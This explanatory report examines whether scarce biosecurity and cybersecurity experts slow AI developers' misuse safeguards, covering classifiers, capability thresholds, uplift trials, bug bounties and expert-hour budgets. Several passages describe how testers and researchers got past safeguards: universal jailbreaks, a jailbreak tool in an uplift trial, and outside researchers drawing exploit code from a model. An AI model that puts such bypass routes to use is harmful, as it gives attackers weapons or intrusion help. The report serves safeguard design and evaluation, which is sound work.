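# The shortage of biosecurity and cybersecurity experts as a limit on preparing AI misuse safeguards

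## What misuse safeguards are and why they call for rare knowledge

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops or detects harmful use of an AI model. Companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, direct their strongest safeguards at attempts to use a model to make biological or chemical weapons or to break into well-defended computer systems. Much of the work is ordinary machine learning and software engineering, but some of it needs people who know how such weapons are made or how real intrusions succeed. Few people may have this knowledge, and a developer that has to wait for them will either finish its safeguards late or release a model with weaker ones.

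### How a request passes through the layers

Developers use several layers of safeguards because they assume that any single one will sometimes fail. The usual layers are limits on access, classifiers (smaller AI systems that flag or block harmful requests and answers), refusals trained into the model, and monitoring of accounts over time. For example, a nursing student might ask a chatbot why the measles vaccine contains live virus.

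The type of account determines how strict the other layers are before the student types anything. An ordinary account gets the standard settings, while a laboratory may get looser ones. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes checking that an organization is legitimate, has basic security and has kept to the usage policy before exempting it from some classifier blocks. Anthropic now applies the same idea to two products, Fable and Mythos, which are one underlying model according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

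The student's question then goes to a classifier. To build its classifiers, Anthropic first wrote a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, that sorts uses of the model into three kinds: prohibited, potentially acceptable but relevant to a weapons threat, and plainly acceptable. Anthropic used the rules to generate synthetic conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. A question about a childhood vaccine is plainly acceptable, so it should pass. If the classifier had flagged the question, the system would have blocked it or, as with the model in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), sent it to a less capable model.

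The next layer is the model itself, which developers train on examples of requests to decline, such as requests for help in acquiring a dangerous pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that this training changes surface behavior but leaves the underlying ability in place, so a cleverly built prompt (a jailbreak) can still draw it out. Refusals have still improved considerably. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers would need to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve in these tests.

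A classifier also checks the answer the student receives. Monitoring happens afterwards, too late to interrupt the conversation, but the software doesn't have to keep pace with a live exchange, so it can examine it more thoroughly and look for patterns across many conversations. A single vaccine question forms no pattern, but the Frontier Model Forum describes a user who gathers information for a weapon bit by bit, with no single prompt alarming enough to trigger a filter.

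### Capability thresholds

Each of these layers also hinders innocent people. Filters block legitimate scientific questions, and identity checks shut out users with good reasons to stay anonymous. Developers therefore keep their strictest safeguards for the models that seem to need them. They identify those models using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's thresholds are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (introduced in September 2023), and OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework (introduced in December 2023).

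Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model has reached it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it, with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model has reached it if it can stand in for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic has in mind a well-resourced team that would otherwise need to recruit one of a handful of world-leading specialists, and that could instead use the model to get all the way from design to deployment.

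OpenAI grades biological and cyber ability separately, and the two levels that matter are High and Critical. High in biology is close to CB-1, which means the model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. High in cybersecurity means, roughly, that a model removes bottlenecks that now keep attackers from working at scale. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical in cybersecurity. The first is that the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them with no human involved. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

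Models have reached these levels in quick succession:

- May 2025: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections (AI Safety Level 3), a stronger tier of safeguards and security that it had designed for models near the weapons threshold.
- Summer 2025: OpenAI announced in June that its models were approaching High in biology, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent as the first to get there.
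- February 2026: OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.
- September 2026: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) identifies as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, after delaying parts of the work to strengthen its protections.

In some of these cases, the developer had not confirmed that its model had reached the threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, so it applied them as a precaution. It also noted that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. OpenAI likewise first announced, on August 7, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it released the model on September 3. A developer may therefore have to start on stronger safeguards before it knows whether it needs them, and only a few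 weeks before release.

### A threshold defined by scarce experts

Anthropic defines its CB-2 threshold by comparison with a human specialist, and judges that none of its models has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) revised the definition in May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text was about assisting moderately resourced teams that already had expert backing. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. Either way, the policy now assumes that very few people know how to develop a novel weapon, and that their scarcity helps protect everyone else.

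The CB-2 wording is good evidence that the field has very few top experts, but it doesn't establish that safeguard work is short of people. Sorting vaccine questions from dangerous ones does not obviously require someone who could design a new pathogen, and the wording is much weaker evidence about the size of the larger group who could review a classifier's mistakes.

Deciding whether a model has crossed CB-2 does take experts, however. For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Of three chemists, two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. Because specialists can disagree this widely, the decision requires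 more than one of them.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that most of Anthropic's conclusion depends on tests run by people rather than on automated ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the latest model, Mythos 5.2, falls short of CB-2, but complained that outsiders cannot tell what result would have counted as crossing it. Mythos 5.2 may be only slightly below that threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic had already called its verdict on Mythos 5 much less clear than those on earlier models, and thought that a model might now replace world-class experts in a few areas.

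### The dual-use problem

An engineer who trains classifiers can measure how often one fires, how much it slows the system down and how easily an attacker gets around it. These measurements don't determine which answers the classifier should block. That is hard to decide in biology because much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses.

Anthropic gives two examples of medical research that involves dangerous material. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. To an engineer with no training in biology, a conversation about purifying such a component looks like a request for a poison. A pharmacologist may recognize the first stage of a drug project, or may notice that a later question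 makes no sense for a drug. Legitimate and harmful requests use the same vocabulary, and they differ in details that mean nothing to someone who has never seen how the work normally goes.

The engineer can also overestimate the danger of a piece of information. The chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin sounds alarming, but it is easy to find, and Anthropic did not design its ASL-3 safeguards to withhold single facts like this (though they often do). People with long experience in biosecurity, including some from the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, had told the company that weapons work is a long process, prone to failure, with one or more steps where people get stuck. A model adds most to the danger by helping repeatedly over a long period. An answer that gets someone past one of those steps therefore matters more than an alarming fact that doesn't, even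 if the answer looks dull, and recognizing it takes some knowledge of where such projects fail.

Judging whether a model's answer is right also takes expertise. A layperson cannot tell a confident wrong answer from a confident right one, and only the right one is much use to an attacker. The people who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures for yield and dose that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while other users carried them forward.

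A user's identity is of limited help in detecting misuse. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and some may really be researchers. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could, in the company's view, have supported weapons development.

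Cybersecurity has a milder form of the same problem. A working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) shows a defender what to fix and gives an attacker a way in. But testers can run an exploit on a test machine to see whether it works, so part of the judging can be automatic. A similar test of a biology answer requires a laboratory, and nobody should run one for the most dangerous answers. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and could count how often the model got its own code to run. It still used expert-led assessments, against a hardened browser and operating system, before it concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

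One exercise suggests that some tasks requiring a biologist may not require a specialist in the exact field. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group gave five teams 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease with an AI model's help. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists with PhDs. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists did notice things that the model missed, such as a tradeoff between resistance genes that act on connected pathways. The evidence is limited, because there were only five teams and planning a defense is a different job from judging whether an answer would help an attacker.

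### The claim in three parts

The claim under examination is that a shortage of domain experts limits how soon developers can have their safeguards ready. A domain expert, in this sense, is a person whose knowledge of biology, weapons or computer intrusion lets them judge whether a model's output would help an attacker. The claim has three parts:

1. Developers cannot do some safeguard tasks without domain experts.
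2. Few people qualify for those tasks.
3. Several projects need those people at the same time.

Each part of this argument can be true or false separately, though people tend to assert them together. If a language model could draft and check classifier rules as well as a virologist, the shortage of virologists wouldn't affect that task. If the task does need a biologist but any competent postdoctoral researcher could do it, the developer can probably solve the problem by paying to hire one. And if few people are qualified but only one project needs them this quarter, that project won't have to wait for others to finish, though it could still run late if it needs more hours than those people have available.

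The first part has the strongest support so far, at least in biology, because the captopril example shows a judgment that an engineer cannot make alone. The second part depends heavily on the task, as the crop disease exercise suggests. The timing of recent releases gives some support to the third. Between early August and late September 2026, OpenAI was preparing Astra while Anthropic revised its biology classifier for Fable 5 and assessed Mythos 5.1 and then Claude Opus 5.5, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But releases in the same month compete for experts only where they need the same kind, and the work on Astra centered on computer intrusion, which a virologist cannot help with.

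## Separating the tasks that need a domain expert from those that do not

Building a safeguard involves several tasks, and someone who is good at one may lack the skills for another. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how the company divided this work. At the beginning, leading experts on biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism, along with academic researchers, advised on how an attacker might use a model, on capability assessments (tests of what a model without safeguards could help someone do) and on the policies for what models may answer. When OpenAI designed its safeguards, trainers with master's degrees and PhDs in biology helped create and check the evaluation data. Domain experts then joined the safeguard red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the safeguards to find weaknesses before real attackers do.

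A trainer with a master's degree in biology is much easier to find than a specialist in bioweapons, so it matters which of the two a task needs. OpenAI's account shows where the company used experts, but not whether someone less qualified could have done the same work. The table below lists the tasks in their usual order. The entries on who can do each task are inferences from what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their methods.

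| Task | What it produces | What must come first | Who can do it | How an unqualified person's mistake would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing how an attacker would proceed | An account of the steps to a weapon or intrusion, and of where people get stuck | Nothing, though capability assessments help | Domain experts, preferably several | Perhaps never, because later tests rest on the same mistake |
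| Writing the classifier rules | A description of allowed and blocked content | The account of the attacker | A policy writer, with a domain expert for the boundary cases | Researchers complain if the rules are too broad; nobody complains if they are too narrow |
| Writing and labelling training examples | Many sample conversations, each marked harmful or harmless | The rules | A language model writes them; people with biology degrees check them | The classifier reacts to alarming words and misses dull but dangerous requests |
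| Grading test answers | A score for how much an answer would help an attacker | Test questions and a scoring guide | Software, once a domain expert has checked the guide; a domain expert for new kinds of answer | Confident nonsense counts as dangerous, or a useful answer in unusual words counts as harmless |
| Safeguard red-teaming | Methods that get past the safeguards, or evidence that they are hard to find | A working safeguard, questions and a way to grade answers | Attack testers | The testers find nothing, and the safeguard looks stronger than it is |
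| Reviewing flagged conversations after launch | Decisions to dismiss, suspend or investigate | A released model with monitoring | Trained reviewers, with a domain expert for unclear cases | Honest scientists lose their accounts, or an attacker keeps one |
| Revising the rules | New rules and a retrained classifier | A reported weakness or a pile of wrongly blocked requests | Engineers retrain; a domain expert decides whether the boundary should move | The classifier blocks more legitimate work, or a new gap opens |

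### Describing the attacker

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which presents the evidence for the protections on Claude Opus 4, assumes that a biological attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic based this account of the attacker on its advisers' view that weapons work is a long process.

Much of the later work rests on this assumption. Because of it, Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that get past a model's safeguards on many harmful requests, and provisionally left short conversations out of its main analysis. If the assumption is wrong, and a novice can get a usable plan in an afternoon and carry it out without the model, the safeguards could pass every test while the danger remained. An engineer would not notice the problem, and an error in this task is less likely to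 be caught later than an error in any other task in the table. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no confident view on whether a novice could do this and that its protection against it is weaker. Experts can also be wrong about it, but they can argue from knowledge of real projects.

### Writing the rules and the examples

Any careful writer could draft the obvious parts of a set of classifier rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the Anthropic study that introduced the method, gives a short example for chemical weapons. Its rules allow lists of common medications, explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry, and block help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up restricted chemicals. The hard cases fall between these, such as the snake venom research that led to the blood pressure drug captopril.

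A developer can avoid some of these hard cases by blocking more requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It admitted that this was too broad, and said it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could. Anthropic did not attribute the decision to a lack of experts, but the case suggests that a developer short of experts can avoid delaying a release by using a cruder rule. Biologists with legitimate questions then get answers from a weaker model. Developers most need domain experts to write a rule that is both narrow and safe.

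Training examples take much less human work than their number suggests. In the method of Sharma and colleagues, a language model that was not trained to refuse writes the synthetic conversations. Another model removes any accidental refusals, and software paraphrases and translates the remaining examples to produce more. The labels come from the rules, so nobody has to read every example.

Somebody should still check a sample of the labels, because a task can look more or less dangerous than it is. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) is a set of 107 biology tasks for AI agents, some routine and others with a risk that the plain text doesn't reveal. Most of the agents refused the routine tasks more often than the risky ones. This is indirect evidence, because a developer's own system works from detailed rules and may do better than a general-purpose agent. But it suggests that a person or program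 that relies on alarming vocabulary could label many routine tasks as risky and risky ones as routine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) also warns that a classifier may misinterpret its rules. People with biology degrees, like OpenAI's trainers, could probably catch most such errors and pass the doubtful cases to a domain expert.

A small number of expert-written questions can also be enough to build a large test. For one test of the Opus 4 classifiers, Anthropic had a biology expert write 25 harmful questions of the kind it expected from a real attacker. Software combined them with known jailbreak techniques to make about 10,000 test prompts, and the classifiers stopped 99.7% of them. Two public question sets were a poor substitute for the expert's questions because they omit the most hazardous material by design. The classifiers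 stopped only 64.6% of one set and 72.3% of the other, but a low score on these sets didn't necessarily mean a weak classifier.

### Grading the answers

Anthropic's classifier studies grade answers automatically. A language model first writes a rubric, which is a list of details that a useful answer should contain. A grading model then counts how many of those details appear in the answer being tested. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), treats an answer as harmful if it scores at least half as many points as the answer of a model without safeguards.

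Once this system is running, it doesn't need a chemist. However, it compares answers with what an unguarded model would write rather than with verified facts, so a mistake that the unguarded model makes repeatedly could end up in the rubric and earn points. An engineer would be unlikely to notice the mistake, but a chemist who read the rubric might. The expert therefore checks a few pages of criteria instead of grading thousands of answers. For nuclear weapons, the expert may also need a security clearance.

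A rubric also cannot show whether a set of answers would together provide real help. Anthropic investigated this with an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Twenty-four people with a technical education but no experience in biology spent up to 16 hours planning how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight also had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model and a tool that ran a working jailbreak, which an expert attack tester had developed. People with extensive biosecurity experience then graded the plans.

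The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with internet search, even though the jailbroken model produced answers about virology and Anthropic had given this group an extra day because of technical problems. The person who built the jailbreak saw it as a success, and biosecurity graders were needed to show that it was of little use to a novice. Each group had only eight people, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks are equally harmless.

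### Getting past a safeguard and judging what comes out

This trial separates two skills that people often group together as "red-teaming". An attack tester is skilled at getting past a model's safeguards but may know little about biology or weapons. Judging whether the resulting answer is dangerous requires a domain expert. OpenAI reports that few people have both skills. Most of its expert red-teamers lack knowledge of biological risk and may be unable to tell whether an answer is harmful, while most biologists have no experience exploiting a model's weaknesses. OpenAI uses each group for different parts of the testing and pairs them for the most sophisticated attacks.

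Anthropic's large red-teaming programs mostly relied on attack testers. Of the four programs in the table below, three were bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report, and one was a public challenge. The Fable 5 bounty used hacking tasks, and the other three programs used questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Program | Participants | Effort | Result | Grading |
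|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, ten questions | 405 people by invitation | About 4,700 hours (90% interval 3,200 to 7,400) | Nobody answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model | Rubrics that a model wrote |
| Anthropic's public challenge, eight questions on chemical weapons | 339 people who got past the first question | 50 hours on average for those who finished, and at least 33 | Four people answered all eight | Rubrics, with feedback to participants |
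| Cunningham and colleagues, eight questions | Bug bounty participants | Over 1,700 hours | Nobody answered all eight in detail comparable to an unguarded model | Rubrics that a model wrote |
| Fable 5 public bounty, hacking tasks | Entrants in an open competition | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, and two that each worked on a single task | Whether the model completed the task |

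Participants in the first three programs didn't need to know much about weapons, because the rubric decided whether an answer was good enough. Those in the public challenge relied on it heavily, and Anthropic found that they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader on the sixth question. A real attacker would have no such grader. The tests still required expert judgment, but in the rubric rather than from the participants, so the results are only as good as the rubric.

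Hours of testing are a poor guide to a safeguard's strength unless one knows who did the testing. Cunningham and colleagues tested an intermediate version of their classifiers in a bug bounty, and no participant found a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the bounty then found several, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Something similar happened with Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and their safeguards, got past the protections on single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer attack, but could not reliably get it to complete one. The public bounty had two successes after about 1,000 hours, both on simpler tasks.

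The comparison isn't fair because the bounty's participants worked under restrictions. Anthropic gave them no way to automate attacks at scale, and they could not go back a step after a block. They also attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with protections very similar to Fable 5's. A separate private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. UK AISI cautioned that the hours it spent do not measure how robust the safeguards are. Anthropic later put the total for Fable 5 at thousands of hours, including work by the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff.

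Even so, both cases suggest that a few excellent attack testers can find what a crowd misses. Such people may well be scarce, but that shortage is separate from the one in biosecurity. Hiring a virologist doesn't help a developer that is short of attack testers, and the developer can keep attacking its classifier without a virologist if it already has good questions and a good rubric. A company that says it can't find enough red-teamers could mean either attack testers or domain experts.

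### Reviewing and revising after launch

At OpenAI, a blocked biology answer triggers an automated review, and a person reviews the case when necessary. OpenAI may suspend the account or, in egregious cases, notify the police. The volume of flags can be large. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 500 of every million exchanges.

A trained reviewer can probably dismiss most such flags, such as those from homework or fiction. The remaining flags are harder to judge because some attackers pose as researchers. The Frontier Model Forum says it is challenging to define abusive patterns accurately without flagging harmless research. Wrongly banning a scientist is also likely to be discovered sooner than missing an attacker, because the scientist will probably complain and the attacker will stay quiet.

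Revising a classifier can be quick if what it should block stays the same. In one experiment that did not obviously need a biologist, Anthropic had a language model generate variations on known jailbreaks and retrained a classifier on them. The share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days longer.

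But the new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of difficult, harmless biology problems, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expects that more examples of harmless advanced biology would help, but a domain expert, rather than an engineer, has to confirm that those examples are harmless. The urgent part of a revision can therefore go ahead without an expert, but restoring access for legitimate users may have to wait for one.

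### Where cybersecurity differs

Automatic checks in cybersecurity can be quite detailed. In ExploitBench, one of the tests that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5, a model has to write attacks on 41 known flaws in V8. A program checks how far each attack got, from a simple crash to full control, and awards up to 16 points. In Anthropic's trial on catastrophic biological scenarios with the same model, outside domain experts had to grade the results.

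Comparing models is also easier. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone for more than two weeks.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company tried the same work on weaker models to find out how serious the report was. Several found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed no ability unique to Fable 5. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine coding. By the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic had reduced false alarms to below their level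 at Fable 5's original launch. In biology, comparing models would have required someone to read all the answers and decide which were correct.

However, running code cannot determine which requests the rules should allow. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign because defenders do it all the time, but debugging malware is prohibited. A person who has never worked in security might not see the difference. Breaking into a system to test it falls in between, because security professionals do this every day with the owner's permission, but criminals also break into systems. Running the code on a test machine can show that a break-in works, but not whether anyone authorized it.

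Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that scores the two kinds of skill separately. One score measures how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and in particular whether it would speed up a domain expert's work. Another measures how much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. If the first score is zero, the scoring stops.

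Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw. The attack code might work equally well in both cases, so running it wouldn't show the difference. Testers can run today's scanners to see what they detect, but judging whether an output would save an experienced attacker much time takes someone who knows how attackers work.

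## Estimating the expert hours a release needs and the people available

Whether experts are scarce depends on how many hours of their work a release needs and how many people could do that work. Developers rarely publish either number, but they do publish some headcounts, mostly in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

### Headcounts in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives headcounts for three exercises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives headcounts for four more, all in biology.

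| Exercise | People | What they did | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological scenario trial | 5 PhD biologists, 5 operational experts, 5 skilled users of language models | Developed attack scenarios with the model, in teams of three | Not stated |
| Anthropic, chemical agent trial | 10 PhD chemists | Worked alone, 7 with the model and 3 with only the internet | Not stated |
| Anthropic, tabletop exercise | 6 PhD biologists, each paired with a language-model expert | Planned a defense against an engineered crop disease | 16 hours |
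| OpenAI, published lab protocols | 19 PhD scientists | Answered test questions to provide a human score | Not stated |
| OpenAI, unpublished lab protocols | 12 PhD experts | Answered test questions to provide a human score | Not stated |
| OpenAI, new tests of biological design | 14 outside experts | Answered a survey that helped to set the scores that would cause concern | Not stated |
| OpenAI, workshop | 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders | Discussed threats, tests and safeguards for future models | 2 days |

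Anthropic's three exercises filled 21 places with PhD scientists, 11 with biologists and 10 with chemists. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone took part twice. If all five biologists from the scenario trial came back for the tabletop exercise, only 16 different scientists took part.

The tabletop exercise used six biologists for 16 hours each, or 96 expert hours. Two of its three generalist teams outscored every team with a specialist. If the other two exercises also took 16 hours per person, which is a guess, the 21 places across all three come to 336 hours.

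This total leaves out the hours of the red-teamers and graders. Anthropic used its own red-teamers and a panel from Deloitte, and outside specialists graded all three exercises. Anthropic mentions two biologists who rated the model as at least equal to a knowledgeable specialist, but doesn't say how many other graders there were. The exercises should have produced 21 pieces of work (five from the scenario teams, ten from the chemists and six from the tabletop pairs). If two graders spent four hours on each piece, grading would add 168 hours.

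The count leaves out the graders, who are probably the scarcest people involved. Anthropic describes the participants in both trials as non-experts even though many had PhDs, presumably because a doctorate in chemistry doesn't teach anyone about weapons. A developer could recruit such participants from any good university. The graders had a harder job, because all five scenario teams produced plans with critical gaps that the graders had to recognize.

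Developers also reuse tests, so adding up OpenAI's 70 places would be misleading. OpenAI had already run the test on unpublished protocols for GPT-5.6, so it did not need to recruit those 12 experts again for Astra. Developers need experts again when models outgrow a test. Astra scored 48% on this one, well above the 36% that marks a strong human expert, and OpenAI is considering retiring it. OpenAI also replaced two of its biological design tests with three new ones. It surveyed the 14 experts to help set thresholds for the new tests, after surveying 20 for the old ones.

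Some experts contribute data rather than time. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test built on 21 private experimental results from seven academics. They had already done the experiments, so sharing the results may have taken them an afternoon. But the test depends on the results being unpublished, so OpenAI will need new ones once these appear in print.

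A release can involve at least eight separate pieces of expert work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a capability assessment, testing by independent outsiders, an evaluation of what the safeguards cover and an evaluation of how well they resist jailbreaks, once for weapons risks and again for cybersecurity. A virologist can contribute little to the four in cybersecurity. Experts may also be needed before testing starts. For its earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind worked with subject matter experts to estimate the costs involved in several high-impact cyberattacks, and a count of test participants would leave them out.

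### Competition between assessments and safeguards

Nearly all of these headcounts come from capability assessments, which developers use to determine whether they need a safeguard. Building the safeguard is separate work, and it competes with assessment when both need the same people in the same weeks.

According to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from the nonprofit SecureBio, employees with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned a version of the model with its refusals removed. After the limited release in June 2026, SecureBio tested the safeguards and found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests. By early September, it had done both kinds of testing on Astra, which refused 83%.

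The assessments probably took much more of the biologists' time than the safeguard tests did. SecureBio tests safeguards with a prepared set of harmful and harmless requests, and a panel of models judges at least some of the answers. The assessments include open-ended questioning, and even a scored task can need a biologist to review the result. For example, in a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, one of Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen get full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts then reviewed it and doubted that the method was efficient or reliable enough to work in practice.

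An expert hour can also serve both assessment and safeguards. At OpenAI's two-day workshop, the same 25 people helped define the threats from a future model at the Critical level, choose tests for it and extend the list of possible safeguards. If each day lasted eight hours, the workshop used 400 expert hours. Counting those hours once for assessment and again for safeguards would overstate the demand.

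### A sample budget for one biology safeguard

Published headcounts are of little help for the safeguard work itself. For instance, OpenAI reports that subject matter experts in biology and cybersecurity validated the examples it uses to test its misuse monitor, but it doesn't say how many experts took part or how long they took. The budget below therefore uses assumed numbers. It covers one biology safeguard that a developer builds from scratch, and it counts only the hours of domain experts, not those of engineers, policy writers or attack testers.

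| Task | Expert hours (assumed) | One way to arrive at the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Describing how an attacker would proceed | 80 | 4 experts for 20 hours each |
| Writing the classifier rules | 60 | 120 boundary cases at 30 minutes each |
| Checking training examples | 200 | 2,400 conversations at 5 minutes each |
| Grading test answers | 120 | 480 answers at 15 minutes each |
| Safeguard red-teaming | 80 | 2 experts for 40 hours each, alongside attack testers |
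| Reviewing cases after launch | 60 | 180 unclear cases at 20 minutes each, over 12 weeks |
| **Total** | **600** | |

Training examples and grading take up 320 of the 600 hours, so errors in those two estimates have the largest effect. If the estimate for examples is 25% too low, the developer needs about 65 more hours, while the same error in the estimate for rules adds 20. Specialists can disagree widely, as the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 did, so a developer may want two of them to read each example independently. That would double the hours for examples to 400 and bring the total to 800.

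The estimate for review after launch is the most likely to be badly wrong, even though it is one of the smallest. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic. At that rate, a service with 10 million exchanges a day would produce 5,000 flags a day, or 420,000 over 12 weeks. The budget allows an expert to look at 180 of them, about one in 2,300. If one flag in a hundred needed an expert, there would be 4,200 cases and 1,400 hours of work, more than twice the whole budget. The review also continues for as long as the model is in use, and even the budgeted five hours a week adds up to 260 hours over a full year.

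The description of the attacker takes only 80 hours, but most of the other 520 depend on it.

The number of people a developer needs depends on how much time each can give. Of the 600 hours, 540 fall before launch. Suppose the developer has four weeks, about as long as OpenAI had between announcing that Astra might be at the Critical level and releasing it. Outside experts with other jobs might manage ten hours a week, or 40 hours each, so the developer would need 14 of them. Five employees could do the same work if each spent 30 hours a week on the safeguard. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that everyone can start on the first day, when nobody can check training examples until the rules exist.

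### Filtering a profession down to a qualified pool

There is no official count of people who can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a biological weapon. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has no occupation for this work. The closest is microbiologist, with roughly 20,000 US jobs. That figure includes many people who check food or medicines for contamination, and it excludes toxicologists, many academic virologists and everyone abroad.

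A planner can still roughly estimate how many experts are available by taking the size of a broad group and multiplying it by a series of shares, one for each requirement. Each share has to describe the people who met the previous requirements, not the whole profession. For example, biologists with experience of weapons programs are more likely than other biologists to work for a government, so a smaller share of them is likely to be available.

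Every share in the table below is an assumption. The middle column uses the geometric mean of the low and high values (the square root of their product), which suits numbers that will be multiplied.

| Filter for biology | Assumed share | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant knowledge, such as a PhD and laboratory work on pathogens or toxins | | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Experience of weapons or of assessing threats | 2–5% | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
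| Free in the weeks when the work has to happen | 10–20% | 10 | 45 | 200 |
| No conflict of interest | 70–90% | 7 | 35 | 180 |
| Permission from employer and government | 50–80% | 4 | 22 | 144 |

The share with weapons experience is the weakest guess, because governments don't publish lists of the people who worked on weapons programs or investigated them. The share who are free is low because most of these people have full-time jobs. OpenAI could get 25 leaders together for two days, but getting them for several weeks would be much harder.

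The share without a conflict of interest is fairly high because working for a competitor doesn't seem to rule an organization out. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a virology test from SecureBio and tests from the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. A more common problem is experts assessing their own work. In Anthropic's red-teaming of Mythos 5, the experts who had guided the model through attack scenarios also rated the feasibility of those scenarios, and found them largely feasible. Avoiding this requires a second group of experts.

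An expert may need permission from more than one party to do the work. An employer may forbid outside work, and some tasks need a security clearance, which a developer can't arrange at short notice. The developer also has to trust the expert. For example, OpenAI shared its detailed attack scenarios only with selected outsiders, since the scenarios could help an attacker.

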